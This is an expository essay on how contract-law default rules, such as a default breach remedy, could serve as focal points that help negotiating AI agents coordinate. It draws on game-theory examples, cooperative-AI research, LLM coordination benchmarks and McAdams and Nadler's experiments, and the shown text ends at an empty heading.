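# Legal default rules as a tool for equilibrium selection among AI agents

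## Contract default rules and the problem of choosing among equilibria

A default rule is a legal term that applies to a contract unless the parties agree otherwise. Much of contract law consists of such rules, which fill gaps in what a contract says the parties owe each other, such as the date of delivery or the compensation for a breach. Lawyers and economists usually value default rules because they spare people the work of writing long contracts. The rules might also help AI agents settle on one of several possible agreements. An AI agent here is an AI system that acts, negotiates or contracts for a person or firm (its principal). Two bargaining agents may face several agreements that are each better for both principals than no deal, and still reach none because each holds out for a different one. Game theorists call this a problem of equilibrium selection, which concerns how parties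 come to play one equilibrium, or stable combination of choices, when several exist.

### Gaps, default rules and mandatory rules

Real contracts always have gaps, meaning matters they don't address. In law and economics, a "complete contingent contract" is an imaginary document that spells out each party's rights and duties in every possible state of affairs. Craswell (1998) points out in *Contract Law* that cost explains many gaps. If an event is very unlikely, negotiating a clause for it would cost the parties more than they could expect to gain, so they leave it out whatever the law provides. A clause for a likelier event may be worth the cost, but the parties can avoid that cost if the rule the law already provides suits them.

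A court that hears a dispute about a gap in a contract has to decide it. Craswell argues that even refusing to enforce any contract with a gap would be a default rule, because it would fix the parties' obligations (they have none) where the contract is silent. A legal system must therefore have default rules and can choose only what they contain.

Familiar examples of default rules in American law come from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on the sale of goods that every state except Louisiana has adopted. If a buyer and a seller intend to conclude a sale but name no price, the buyer owes a reasonable price as of the time of delivery. If they name no delivery date, the seller has a reasonable time to deliver. A merchant who deals in goods of that kind also gives an implied warranty, which applies even if the contract doesn't mention it, that the goods are fit for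 their ordinary purpose. The parties can opt out of all these rules by agreeing to express terms, such as a fixed price, a delivery date, or a sale "as is."

A mandatory rule, by contrast, is a legal term that the parties cannot change by agreement. The Code's duty of good faith is an example. A buyer and a seller may set reasonable standards for what good faith requires, but a clause that frees one side from the duty has no effect.

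Default rules mostly determine the remedy for breach. Courts in common-law countries ordinarily award the injured party enough money to put it in the position it would have been in if the contract had been performed, which can include lost profits. The parties may agree on a narrower remedy, such as repayment of what the injured party spent in reliance on the contract.

### Three games

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The parties have something to select only when a game has more than one equilibrium. Each cell in the tables below lists the payoff to the party that chooses the row, then the payoff to the party that chooses the column. The payoffs for the first two games come from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out a research program on cooperation among people and AI systems.

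In the prisoner's dilemma each party can cooperate or defect.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each party gets more by defecting, whatever the other does: 1.5 instead of 1 if the other cooperates, and 0 instead of −0.5 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get 0, although both would have got 1 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and the parties have no trouble finding it. Pointing them to mutual cooperation would not help, because each would still gain by defecting. They need an enforceable promise or a penalty for defecting.

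In hawk-dove, also known as chicken, two parties want the same thing, and each can fight for it (hawk) or give way (dove).

| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Hawk** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each party does best by doing the opposite of what it expects the other to do. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one party fights and the other gives way, and each party prefers the one in which it wins. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each party independently fights with probability one half, so they clash a quarter of the time and each has an expected payoff of 0.75.

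In the battle of the sexes, which newer papers often call Bach or Stravinsky, both players want to match but prefer different matches. Suppose a buyer and a supplier have agreed on every term of a contract except the remedy for breach, which they leave to their AI agents. Each agent must name a remedy without seeing the other's answer. The buyer prefers a remedy that covers lost profits, and the supplier prefers one limited to out-of-pocket loss. If the answers differ, the deal falls through.

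| Buyer's agent (rows), supplier's agent (columns) | Lost profits | Out-of-pocket loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Lost profits** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Out-of-pocket loss** | 0, 0 | 4, 6 |

Both matches are equilibria, because an agent that switches alone gets 0 instead of 6 or 4. As in hawk-dove, both parties want to avoid a clash but prefer different ways of avoiding it, and the payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium to expect.

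When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated, the parties again face a choice among equilibria. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) explains that mutual cooperation can then be stable because each party expects the other to retaliate if it defects. Suppose each party values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, and each cooperates until the other defects and defects ever after. Continued cooperation yields 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ), while defection yields 1.5 once and nothing later, so cooperation is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least one third. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and so are many lopsided arrangements. For example, patient parties could sustain a pattern in which one of them defects in every third round and the other keeps cooperating, for average payoffs of about 1.17 and 0.5, since both would do worse if cooperation collapsed.

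### What a shared rule is worth

The remedy game also has a mixed equilibrium, which shows how much the two agents lose when they have no common way to choose. Let *q* be the probability that the supplier's agent names lost profits. The buyer's agent then gets 6*q* on average from naming lost profits and 4(1 − *q*) from naming out-of-pocket loss. It is willing to randomize only if the two are equal, which requires *q* = 0.4. So the supplier's agent names out-of-pocket loss, its favorite, with probability 0.6, and by the same calculation the buyer's agent names lost profits with probability 0.6.

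The agents match on lost profits with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and on out-of-pocket loss with the same probability, so they match 48 percent of the time. They fail to match when both insist on their favorites (36 percent) or both give way (16 percent). Each agent's expected payoff is 2.4.

Both agents could instead follow the same rule for choosing, each knowing that the other does. If the rule selects lost profits, the buyer gets 6 and the supplier gets 4. The supplier would prefer the opposite rule, but 4 is still well above 2.4.

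Talking does not reliably replace such a rule. When interests coincide, one party can announce its choice and the other will follow. When they conflict, as in the game of chicken, Dafoe and colleagues observe that a party may pretend not to hear or believe an unwelcome announcement, and the two may collide even if they can talk freely. A credible commitment to one option works better if only one side makes it. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) simulates the battle of the sexes and finds that two players earned nothing when each kept to its favorite option. When the same kind of player met agents that learn from experience, it got its favorite because the learning agents adapted to it. A principal who expects flexible partners therefore has a reason to deploy a stubborn agent, but if every principal reasons this way, the stubborn agents will meet each other and fail to coordinate.

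### Normative disagreement

Research on cooperative AI has found that agents can also fail to cooperate because their standards of fairness differ. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers principals who train their agents separately and deploy them without coordinating first. It defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria (in each, neither party can do better unless the other does worse) over which the principals have conflicting preferences. To choose among these equilibria, an agent needs a standard, which the paper expresses as a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome by what both parties get. The paper uses the term "normative disagreement" for cases where the two sides have trained their agents on inconsistent welfare functions.

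The remedy game is too simple to produce it because the payoffs are symmetric, with the outcome (6, 4) mirrored by (4, 6). The agents could toss a coin that both can see, for an average of 5 each. Every impartial welfare function, meaning one whose score stays the same when the parties trade places, recommends the coin. Both agents must still accept the toss, and Stastny and colleagues assume principals reasonable enough to do so.

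Reasonable principals can disagree about which equilibrium to choose when payoffs are unequal. In the paper's asymmetric battle of the sexes, the players get (4, 1) if both choose the first option, (2, 2) if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ.

| | Payoffs | Sum | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first option | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose the second option | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
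| Shared coin toss (average) | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A utilitarian standard, which maximizes the sum, selects the first option. An egalitarian standard, which gives priority to the worse-off party, selects the second. The mathematician John Nash's standard, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, selects the coin flip. Breach remedies could easily present a similar conflict, since a lost-profits rule might create more total value while a narrower rule divides it more evenly. Impartial standards do exclude some outcomes, as all three select (15, 10) over (1, 11), but more than one outcome can remain.

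To test what happens when such agents meet, the researchers used two learning algorithms that produce cooperation in simpler games. One adjusts its behavior to account for how the other player will learn from it. The other, a form of tit-for-tat, learns a policy that maximizes a given welfare function and punishes a partner that departs from that policy. Each agent played with the partner it had trained alongside and with strangers. Strangers typically cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a grid game with a similar structure. Those games have many equilibria, but one cooperative outcome stands out in each and served as a focal point. In two asymmetric bargaining games, agents did somewhat worse with strangers that shared their welfare function than with their training partners, and much worse with strangers that did not share it.

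A clash of standards can do severe harm or almost none, depending on which player holds which standard. In the harder bargaining game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and the coins worth the most to the pair take both players to collect and favor one of them. On a scale where 0 is a breakdown and 1 is the best result by at least one of the standards in use, two utilitarian tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse ones scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12 with the roles assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped. The tit-for-tat agents also classed some moves that followed a different fair standard as defection, and retaliated.

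The proposed answer was a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. In the experiments, an adaptive agent has a list of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its list. If the partner seems to be cheating, the agent punishes it. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one agent adaptive raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent, and making both adaptive raised it to 0.91. In the simpler matrix game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no welfare function in common.

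However, an agent that will accept either standard ends up with its partner's whenever the partner accepts only one. Principals thus have a motive to keep their lists short, and short lists may not overlap. Stastny and colleagues regard this tradeoff between securing a preferred standard and reaching agreement as the basic limit of the approach. Their agents also had full knowledge of each other's payoffs, which firms in a negotiation seldom have, and relied on a list and a switching procedure that the researchers wrote by hand.

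### The same problem in language models

The 2021 experiments used small, purpose-built learners. The large language models behind the agents that now negotiate for firms can also fail to coordinate, though their training on a great deal of text about fairness and contracts might give them more common ground. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) again names incompatible equilibria as a possible cause of conflict between AI agents, and reports a small test of clashing conventions. Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers yield to an ambulance by moving right, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training, even though neither driver had anything to gain from its own convention. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the failures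 came from the conventions the copies had learned, and a more capable model with the wrong convention could fail in the same way.

Willingness to cooperate is separate from agreement on terms. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games and found cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. The more cooperative models, however, did not demand a smaller share in bargaining games. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models were surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma but did less well in coordination games. It also reports that coordination improved significantly when a prompt made the model predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

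*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. It contains 1,535 written scenarios about high-stakes decisions, 141 of which have the structure of the battle of the sexes. Fifteen models each played both roles, with no communication between the two. On average they matched in 47 percent of the battle-of-the-sexes scenarios, compared with 80 percent in scenarios where the players did not care which option they matched on. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 68 percent and the weakest, GPT-5 Nano, 23 percent. These rates may not hold for the stronger models that have appeared since.

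The 47 percent is close to the 48 percent of the mixed equilibrium in the remedy game only by coincidence, because the models were not randomizing. When the researchers repeated a sample of scenarios from all the games five times, about 92 percent of the draws reproduced the most common outcome. The failures came largely from two copies of one model each choosing its own side's option. Pairing different models raised the match rate by about 6 points because it broke that symmetry. Showing only the payoffs, without the story, lowered the rate by 23 points on average, which suggests that the stories contained cues the models could use to coordinate.

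Cobben and colleagues also tested the effect of telling each player that a respected independent mediator had recommended a particular action. Across all six types of game and six models, the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff rose by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62 percent, the largest gain of any intervention they tested. The prompt also described the recommendation as the balanced choice, so the gain may be due as much to persuasion as to coordination. Still, the result is consistent with a broader suggestion by Dafoe and colleagues that legal systems are among the institutions that can help parties select an equilibrium.

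The buyer's and the supplier's agents lack a shared standard for the open term. Contract law's default might serve as one, since both agents can look it up and neither firm wrote it.

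## How a legal default can lead parties to the same outcome

A default rule can influence a negotiation in two ways. The fallback effect arises because the default determines what the parties get if they leave a matter open, so each party compares any offer with that result. The focal effect arises because the default gives each party a reason to expect the other to choose a particular term, and it can operate even if the default will never apply. Only the focal effect matters in the remedy game, where the agents lose the deal unless they name the same remedy. Agents that negotiate over several terms and a price are usually subject to both effects.

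### The fallback effect

Suppose the payoffs in the remedy game change. A lost-profits remedy is still worth 6 to the buyer and 4 to the supplier, but a remedy limited to out-of-pocket loss is now worth 4 to the buyer and 8 to the supplier. The out-of-pocket remedy has the higher total value, 12 rather than 10. The parties can also make side payments, for instance by adjusting the price.

If lost profits is the default, the supplier has to pay the buyer to accept the narrower remedy, out-of-pocket loss. The switch lowers the buyer's payoff by 2 and raises the supplier's by 4, for a net gain of 2. If they divide that gain equally, the supplier pays the buyer 3, leaving the buyer with 7 and the supplier with 5. If out-of-pocket loss is the default, the parties already have the remedy with the higher total, so nobody pays anything, and the buyer gets 4 and the supplier 8. The contract contains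 the same remedy under either default.

| What applies if the parties don't agree on a remedy | Buyer gets | Supplier gets | Supplier pays buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost profits (6, 4) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| No contract (0, 0) | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Out-of-pocket loss (4, 8) | 4 | 8 | 0 |

If the fallback gives the buyer *b* and the supplier *s*, the best available term is worth *T* in total, and the two split the gain over the fallback equally, the buyer gets *b* + (*T* − *b* − *s*)/2.

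Equal division is an assumption, and agents could hold out for different payments, but the default narrows the range they can disagree over. With lost profits as the fallback, both sides accept the narrower remedy for any payment between 2 and 4, whereas with no contract as the fallback, the payment could be anything from 8 in the buyer's favor to 4 in the supplier's. If the parties fail to agree, they also forgo a joint gain of only 2 under the lost-profits default, instead of 12 with no contract.

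A default is a real fallback only if the parties will have a contract whether or not they settle the term in question, as when two firms discover a gap after signing. Before signing, either side can walk away, so the fallback is no contract, whatever default the law provides. Economists have therefore usually assumed that contract defaults do not affect how the parties divide their gains. However, Richard McAdams (2000) points out in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* that in several experiments the party favored by the default tended to get more.

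The endowment effect, people's attachment to what they already have, may partly explain this. McAdams suggests that the default also serves as a baseline for bargaining. Each side expects the other to want compensation for giving up something the default would provide. That makes a demand for compensation credible, even though neither side is entitled to anything until both sign. If so, the focal effect can produce the same division as the fallback effect, and nobody could tell the two apart from completed deals alone.

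### The focal effect

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people in New Haven where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place or time. More than half chose Grand Central Station and almost all chose noon, as McAdams recounts, although the payoffs did not favor that place or time.

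Schelling thought that focal points would also help people whose interests conflict. In another imagined case, one person has lost $16 and a second has found it, and they keep the money only if they agree on how to divide it. After bargaining fails, a respected mediator proposes $11 for the loser and $5 for the finder, and each must write down a demand without seeing the other's. All of Schelling's respondents, including those in the role of the finder, accepted the proposed split.

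A default rule might work in the same way as the mediator's proposal. In the original remedy game, with payoffs of (6, 4) and (4, 6), the argument has four steps:

1. The game has more than one equilibrium. The agents can match on lost profits or on out-of-pocket loss.
2. The default is common knowledge. Each agent knows that the law provides for lost profits, knows that the other knows it, and so on.
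3. Each agent therefore expects the other to name lost profits.
4. Given that expectation, naming lost profits is each agent's best reply. Even the supplier's agent gets 4 by naming it and nothing by naming its favorite.

McAdams calls this an expressive theory of law because it holds that law influences behavior through what it expresses as well as through sanctions. A bystander who directs traffic when the lights fail can also influence behavior through expression. A driver who sees the bystander wave the other car on will stop, expecting that car to go, even if the driver fears no penalty and doesn't think the bystander has any authority.

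Game theory has a general concept for behavior that follows an outside signal, the correlated equilibrium, which the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A device picks a combination of actions according to known probabilities and tells each party only its own part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no party can gain by departing from its recommendation when the others follow theirs. In symbols, for every action *a* that the device may recommend to a party, and every alternative *a*′,

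E[*u*(*a*, others' actions) | *a*] ≥ E[*u*(*a*′, others' actions) | *a*],

where *u* is the party's payoff and the expectation takes into account what the recommendation reveals about the others' actions.

The shared coin toss in the remedy game is a device of this kind, because an agent that ignored the coin while the other followed it would get nothing. A default rule is simpler because it always points to the same equilibrium. It removes the risk of a mismatch just as well, but the same side gets the smaller payoff in every contract the rule covers.

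Karol Zdybel's *Customary rules versus designed rules* likens all deliberate lawmaking to the construction of correlated equilibria. When a custom develops, people find out by trial and error which arrangements others will accept, and this favors simple rules. A lawmaker can announce a complicated rule at once, and people can test whether others follow it without first discovering each of its parts. But nobody can reject one part without undermining the expectations that support the rest, so a designed rule can survive even if it contains mistakes or favors to special interests.

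In a correlated equilibrium, each party does best by following the device if the others follow it, but the definition does not explain why a party should expect them to. McAdams argues that people tend to choose an option that somebody has publicly singled out, and that law has advantages over other public messages. Legislatures and the press publicize it, and it stands out from private advice because there is usually only one official rule on a given point. Once people notice that behavior follows the rules, they have more reason to expect that it will do so again. McAdams gives the example of medieval Iceland, where for several centuries the courts had no power to enforce their judgments. A judgment still made the winner's kin more likely to fight for the remedy and the loser's allies more likely to stay away.

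In *The republic of beliefs*, the economist Kaushik Basu extends this reasoning to laws that do have sanctions, since a sanction works only if people expect officials to impose it. In slides on the idea, Basu starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 7 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 8 while the other player gets 1. A fine of 2 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. But a fine written into law has no effect by itself, so Basu adds a third player who decides whether it applies. That player prefers to apply the fine when both of the others cooperate (1 instead of 0) and prefers not to when either defects (2 instead of 1). The larger game has two equilibria, one in which the fine applies and both players cooperate, and one in which it does not apply and both defect.

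The fallback effect depends on expectations in the same way. Lost profits are worth 6 to the buyer as a fallback only if both parties believe a court would award them.

### Conditions for a focal effect

A default cannot help parties choose among equilibria if there is only one. This happens when the supplier would rather have no contract than pay lost profits, and the buyer would rather have no contract than accept the narrower remedy. Each then does best to insist on its own term whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is no deal.

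The agents also need some idea of each other's payoffs to know which kind of game they are in. Zdybel criticizes much of the literature for assuming that people choose from a known list of equilibria, when in practice they must first discover what others would accept. Experiments suggest that this uncertainty makes coordination harder. In *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) describe a study in which players who knew only their own payoffs followed a focal cue less often than players who knew that their interests conflicted.

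Strict common knowledge requires an infinite series of beliefs about beliefs. McAdams thinks the parties need only the first few beliefs in the series and some reason to hold the rest. Even so, people often do not know the law, and a rule that they interpret differently cannot align their expectations. AI agents can look up a rule more easily than people can, but each must also believe that the other has consulted the same rule, and two firms in different countries may start from different defaults. A vague default is little better, since agents who both know that the law requires "a reasonable price" still have no specific number to converge on. A default remedy or place of delivery gives them a more definite answer.

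The step from knowing the rule to expecting the other party to follow it is the least secure. Logic alone doesn't require that expectation, especially when there are only two options, because a rule that names one also singles out the other as the only one it doesn't name. McAdams concedes this and relies on evidence about how people behave. In one experiment, 35 percent of people who could name any flower said "rose," compared with 67 percent of those trying to match a partner, who were evidently thinking about what others would say. In another, with three equally good ways to match, a recommendation from the experimenters raised the rate of coordination from 40 to 98 percent.

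Recommendations had less influence when they always favored the same side and an equal division was available. McAdams describes an experiment in which people played a two-player game six times with randomly chosen partners, with possible payoffs of (7, 3), (5, 5) and (3, 7). When the experimenters recommended the same unequal outcome every time, some players followed the recommendation, but more than half kept to the equal outcome. When the recommendation alternated between the two unequal outcomes, giving each player the larger payoff three times, all the players eventually followed it. A firm that buys under some contracts and sells under others may likewise be more willing to accept a default that favors buyers than a firm that only sells.

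An expectation must also be strong enough to make following the default worthwhile. Suppose the supplier's agent believes that the buyer's agent will name lost profits with probability *p*. The supplier's agent gets 4*p* on average by naming lost profits and 6(1 − *p*) by insisting on out-of-pocket loss, so it should give way only if *p* is above 0.6. In general, if a party gets *L* from its favorite match and *S* from the other, it should give way when the probability that the other side will insist exceeds *L*/(*L* + *S*). If the payoffs were 10 and 1, that threshold would be about 91 percent. The default therefore has to change expectations more as the conflict of interest grows.

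Some parties may not share the payoffs that make a default effective. McAdams gives the example of an unusually strong fighter who expects to win a violent dispute and so has no reason to give way to a rule. Parties may also avoid the game if failing to coordinate could be very harmful. Pilots would take expensive precautions, or stop flying, if only an unenforced proclamation kept their planes apart. McAdams concludes that the focal effect supplements sanctions rather than replacing them.

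### Experiments with legal rules

A theory of focal points can seem to explain any outcome, since an observer can always find something that made the outcome stand out. *Richard McAdams’ The Expressive Powers of Law*, Eric Posner's review of a later book by McAdams, made a similar complaint about earlier game-theoretic work on social norms, which seemed "able to explain too much." An experiment can avoid this problem by fixing the rule in advance and comparing people who know about it with people who do not.

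*Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008) reports two such experiments, in which participants imagined themselves in a dispute and chose whether to insist or give way. People may obey a rule because they fear a penalty or think the rule is legitimate. To separate the focal effect from these motives, McAdams and Nadler left penalties out of the stories and gave some participants a version of the dispute with only one equilibrium. Legitimacy should affect choices in both versions, while a focal effect should appear only in the version with several equilibria.

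The remedy game comes from the contract experiment, in which 92 students at a midwestern US law school each imagined negotiating with a man named George. George preferred lost profits as the remedy, while the student preferred out-of-pocket loss. Some students read that the law had no default remedy, and others read that the default was lost profits.

In the battle-of-the-sexes version, 72 percent of participants insisted on their own remedy when there was no default, compared with 42 percent when the default favored George. In the other version, each side preferred no contract to the other's remedy, and the share who insisted fell from 90 to 78 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. This second version has only one equilibrium. The researchers call it a prisoner's dilemma, though strictly it is not one, because the parties would also have no contract if both gave way.

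The default in this scenario could never take effect, because the parties had agreed to specify a remedy and would have no contract if their choices didn't match. The 30-percentage-point drop therefore cannot come from the fallback effect, which makes the experiment unusually relevant to agents that must agree on an express term.

The other experiment had 361 participants after the researchers excluded people who misunderstood the instructions. In the story, the participant had adopted a cat, a thief had stolen it, and someone named Morgan had bought it in good faith. The participant and Morgan had to decide at the same time whether to insist on having the cat. If only one insisted, that person got the cat, which was worth $400, and the other got nothing. If both gave way, a friend took the cat and let them visit, which was worth $100 to each.

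If both parties insisted in the hawk-dove version, the cat would go to a distant shelter and might die, a loss of $200 to each. If both insisted in the prisoner's dilemma version, it would go to a good home far away, which was worth $50 to each. Some participants read that no court had ever decided such a case, and others read that the law made Morgan the owner. In both conditions, the police and the courts would do nothing. The experiment used a rule about ownership rather than a contract default, but it tests the same mechanism.

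| Share of participants who insisted | No rule | Rule favoring the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, battle of the sexes | 72% | 42% |
| Contract, one equilibrium | 90% | 78% |
| Cat, hawk-dove | 44% | 27% |
| Cat, prisoner's dilemma | 66% | 64% |

The pattern fits the theory, and the falls from 72 to 42 percent and from 44 to 27 percent are both statistically significant. But the argument that these are focal effects also requires the rule to have had a larger effect where there were several equilibria than where there was one. A significant result in one game and an insignificant result in the other do not establish that difference. In the cat experiment, the direct test of the difference was not significant (p = 0.12).

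McAdams and Nadler report a significant difference for the contract experiment, with a test statistic of 4.41, but their percentages do not support it. The percentages and the other test results imply groups of 25 and 19 people in the battle of the sexes and 30 and 18 in the other version. The same kind of test on those numbers gives a statistic of about 0.1, well below the 3.84 needed for significance. The two experiments are therefore good evidence that a rule without sanctions can make people give way in coordination games, but weaker evidence that it does so by creating a focal point rather than through respect for the law.

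Some details of the cat experiment support the focal explanation. In a pilot study, about 22 percent of those who read the prisoner's dilemma version without the dollar values ranked the outcomes in a way that gave the game several equilibria. If some participants in the main experiment did the same, the contrast between the two versions would have been harder to detect. The 97 participants who said they chose what they thought was deserved paid almost no attention to the law, but among those who said they had calculated the best outcome, the law had more influence in the hawk-dove version, as the theory predicts.

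The experiments measured only the side that the rule disfavored, so the effect on agreement has to be calculated. If both sides in the contract story insist 72 percent of the time, they agree in about 40 percent of cases. If the default reduces one side's insistence to 42 percent and the other side always insists, they agree in 58 percent of cases, which is an improvement but still leaves more than two deals in five failing.

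In the cat story, the rule could cause more clashes. If both sides insist 44 percent of the time, they clash in 19 percent of cases. If the rule reduces one side's insistence to 27 percent and makes the other certain to insist, they clash in 27 percent. More pairs still reach an equilibrium, 73 percent instead of 49, because it becomes much rarer for both to give way.

All these choices were hypothetical. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003), used an abstract hawk-dove game and paid participants real money. Messages that highlighted one equilibrium tended to produce it, even when a mechanical spinner had chosen the message at random. A message from another participant had a significantly stronger effect than one from the spinner only if that participant had earned the role on merit. People probably don't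 follow a spinner out of respect for its authority, so this study is better evidence of a focal effect, though it didn't mention law.

### How conflicting interests weaken focal points

Other experiments with real payments suggest that a focal point can lose its influence once the parties prefer different outcomes. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs of players choose between options labeled X and Y, and paid them only if they matched. When every match paid $5 to each player, 76 percent chose X, so 64 percent of randomly formed pairs would match.

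The researchers then changed the payoffs so that the two players preferred different options. Each option paid one player $5 and the other more. When the larger payoff was $5.10, 52 percent chose X and the expected rate of matching fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent that coin tosses would produce. The rate was 46 percent when the larger payoff was $6 and 47 percent when it was $10.

The unequal payoffs seem to have changed how people reasoned. The size of the conflict cannot explain the result, because by the formula above, a player who stands to gain an extra 10 cents should give way on a belief only slightly stronger than even odds. When all matches are equally good, players can look for the option that stands out, but once the payoffs differ, many start to guess whether the other player will be selfish. In the 10-cent game, the players who would have gained from X chose it less often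 than the players who would have lost, as though each side expected the other to pursue the extra dime. In the games with larger differences, most players on both sides chose their own favorite, and both patterns lead to mismatches.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran similar games with payoffs ranging from a tenth to three times the original amounts. Larger stakes led more players to choose the prominent label when their interests coincided. When their interests conflicted, however, the rate of coordination did not change with the stakes and stayed close to the rate in the mixed equilibrium, so the label did little to help them coordinate.

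Isoni and colleagues review experiments in which a different kind of cue worked better. Two players see a board with valuable discs and a base for each player. Each player claims discs without seeing the other's claims, and both get nothing if they claim the same disc. The simplest games have two discs of different value. If one disc lies near each base, the positions suggest that each player should take the nearer disc, although this leaves one of them with less. The table compares these games with versions that lack this cue. The second column gives the formula's threshold for the player whose nearer disc is worth less.

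| Values of the two discs | How sure the disadvantaged player must be | Share of available value obtained, positions suggest a division | Same, positions give no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 55% | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 73% | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 91% | 37% | 35% |

The positions helped even when interests conflicted, but they helped less as the conflict grew. The benefit was statistically significant when the values were 6 and 5 or 8 and 3, but not when they were 10 and 1. A further experiment separated conflict from inequality by using a game in which the same player gets more in both equilibria, so the players have no conflict over which one to choose. Players coordinated better in this game than in the battle of the sexes, even when one got 17 and the other 4. Evidently, unequal payoffs hindered coordination less than conflict over who would get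 more.

A legal default is more like the positions of the discs than like the letter X, because it concerns the matter in dispute and indicates who should get what, while a letter on an option is arbitrary. Isoni and colleagues find that cues that pick out a player tend to work better than cues that pick out a strategy. In one battle-of-the-sexes experiment, the first player's favorite outcome occurred in 19 percent of games when nothing distinguished the players, 62 percent when that player moved first but the other could not see the move, and 96 percent when that player could send a nonbinding message. Isoni and colleagues suggest that such cues may work because they directly identify who gets more. Many contract defaults also do this by assigning a right or a burden to the buyer or the seller.

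This difference may explain why McAdams and Nadler found a large effect and Crawford and colleagues did not, but none of these experiments compares a legal default with an arbitrary label in the same game. The contract experiment was also small, and its participants had studied law. Culture may also matter. In a study of Indian and American players, the Indians followed a cue toward an unequal outcome more readily, while the Americans responded more strongly when the cue favored the equal one.

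Most of these experiments prevented the players from talking, whereas agents that negotiate a contract can exchange many offers. Schelling expected focal points to matter in open bargaining too, because when talks have a deadline, each side must guess at the last moment what the other will do. In a version of the disc experiment with 90 seconds of visible claims and counterclaims, players first made sure that they wasted no value and then looked for the least unequal division. The positions of the discs mattered only when several divisions were equally good on both counts, and then they influenced who got the larger share.

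Parties may pass over a default that wastes value or gives nearly everything to one side, and choose an outcome that stands out because of its payoffs. They may also choose a compromise between two focal points. In one experiment, two players divided £10 that they could collect only by pooling four aces. Players who had contributed three of the aces could have claimed a proportional share of £7.50, but only 12 percent did so. About half asked for an equal share of £5, and 24 percent asked for £6, which is between the two.

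## Majoritarian defaults, which copy what most parties would choose

Almost any default can point two agents to the same term, but lawmakers still have to choose which default to set. The usual advice in law and economics is to fill a gap with the term that most parties of that kind would have agreed on. Craswell notes that Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the label "majoritarian" for such defaults in 1989. The main argument for them is that parties who would have chosen the term anyway don't have to pay to write it.

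### The hypothetical bargain

To find the right term, a court or legislature constructs a hypothetical bargain, the agreement the parties would have reached if they had discussed the matter. Economists assume the parties would have picked the term with the largest total gain, even if it favored one side, because they could adjust the price to compensate the other. In the remedy game with side payments, the hypothetical bargain therefore contains the out-of-pocket remedy, which has the higher total value.

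Craswell gives two reasons for making this term the default. When an event is too unlikely to justify writing a clause for it, the parties get the best term only if the law supplies it. When a clause would be worth writing, a suitable default saves them the cost of drafting it.

Both reasons become less clear if the parties misjudge their own interests. Suppose lost profits would be the better remedy, but most firms wrongly prefer another. If opting out is easy, Craswell suggests, lawmakers might as well adopt the remedy firms prefer, because firms will write it into their contracts anyway. If opting out is difficult, lawmakers may do better to choose lost profits, since firms will probably leave that default in place.

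### One term for everyone or a term for each pair

An untailored default applies the same term to every contract of a given type, while a tailored default applies the term that would best suit the particular parties.

*The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project* (Schwartz and Scott, 2016) illustrates the choice with the time a buyer has to report defective goods. Ninety days might suit machinery but not wheat, which spoils. Lawmakers could set a different period for each trade, or they could require notice within a "reasonable" time and leave courts to decide what is reasonable in each case. The Uniform Commercial Code often takes the second approach.

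Tailoring leaves fewer pairs with the wrong term, but Craswell points out that vague standards lead to more litigation, that judges sometimes apply them wrongly, and that the parties may struggle to predict the result. Unpredictability matters most to agents, which need a definite term to converge on. Better prediction might help, since language models in *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman 2026) recovered 88 percent of the terms removed from real contracts.

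### What a default costs

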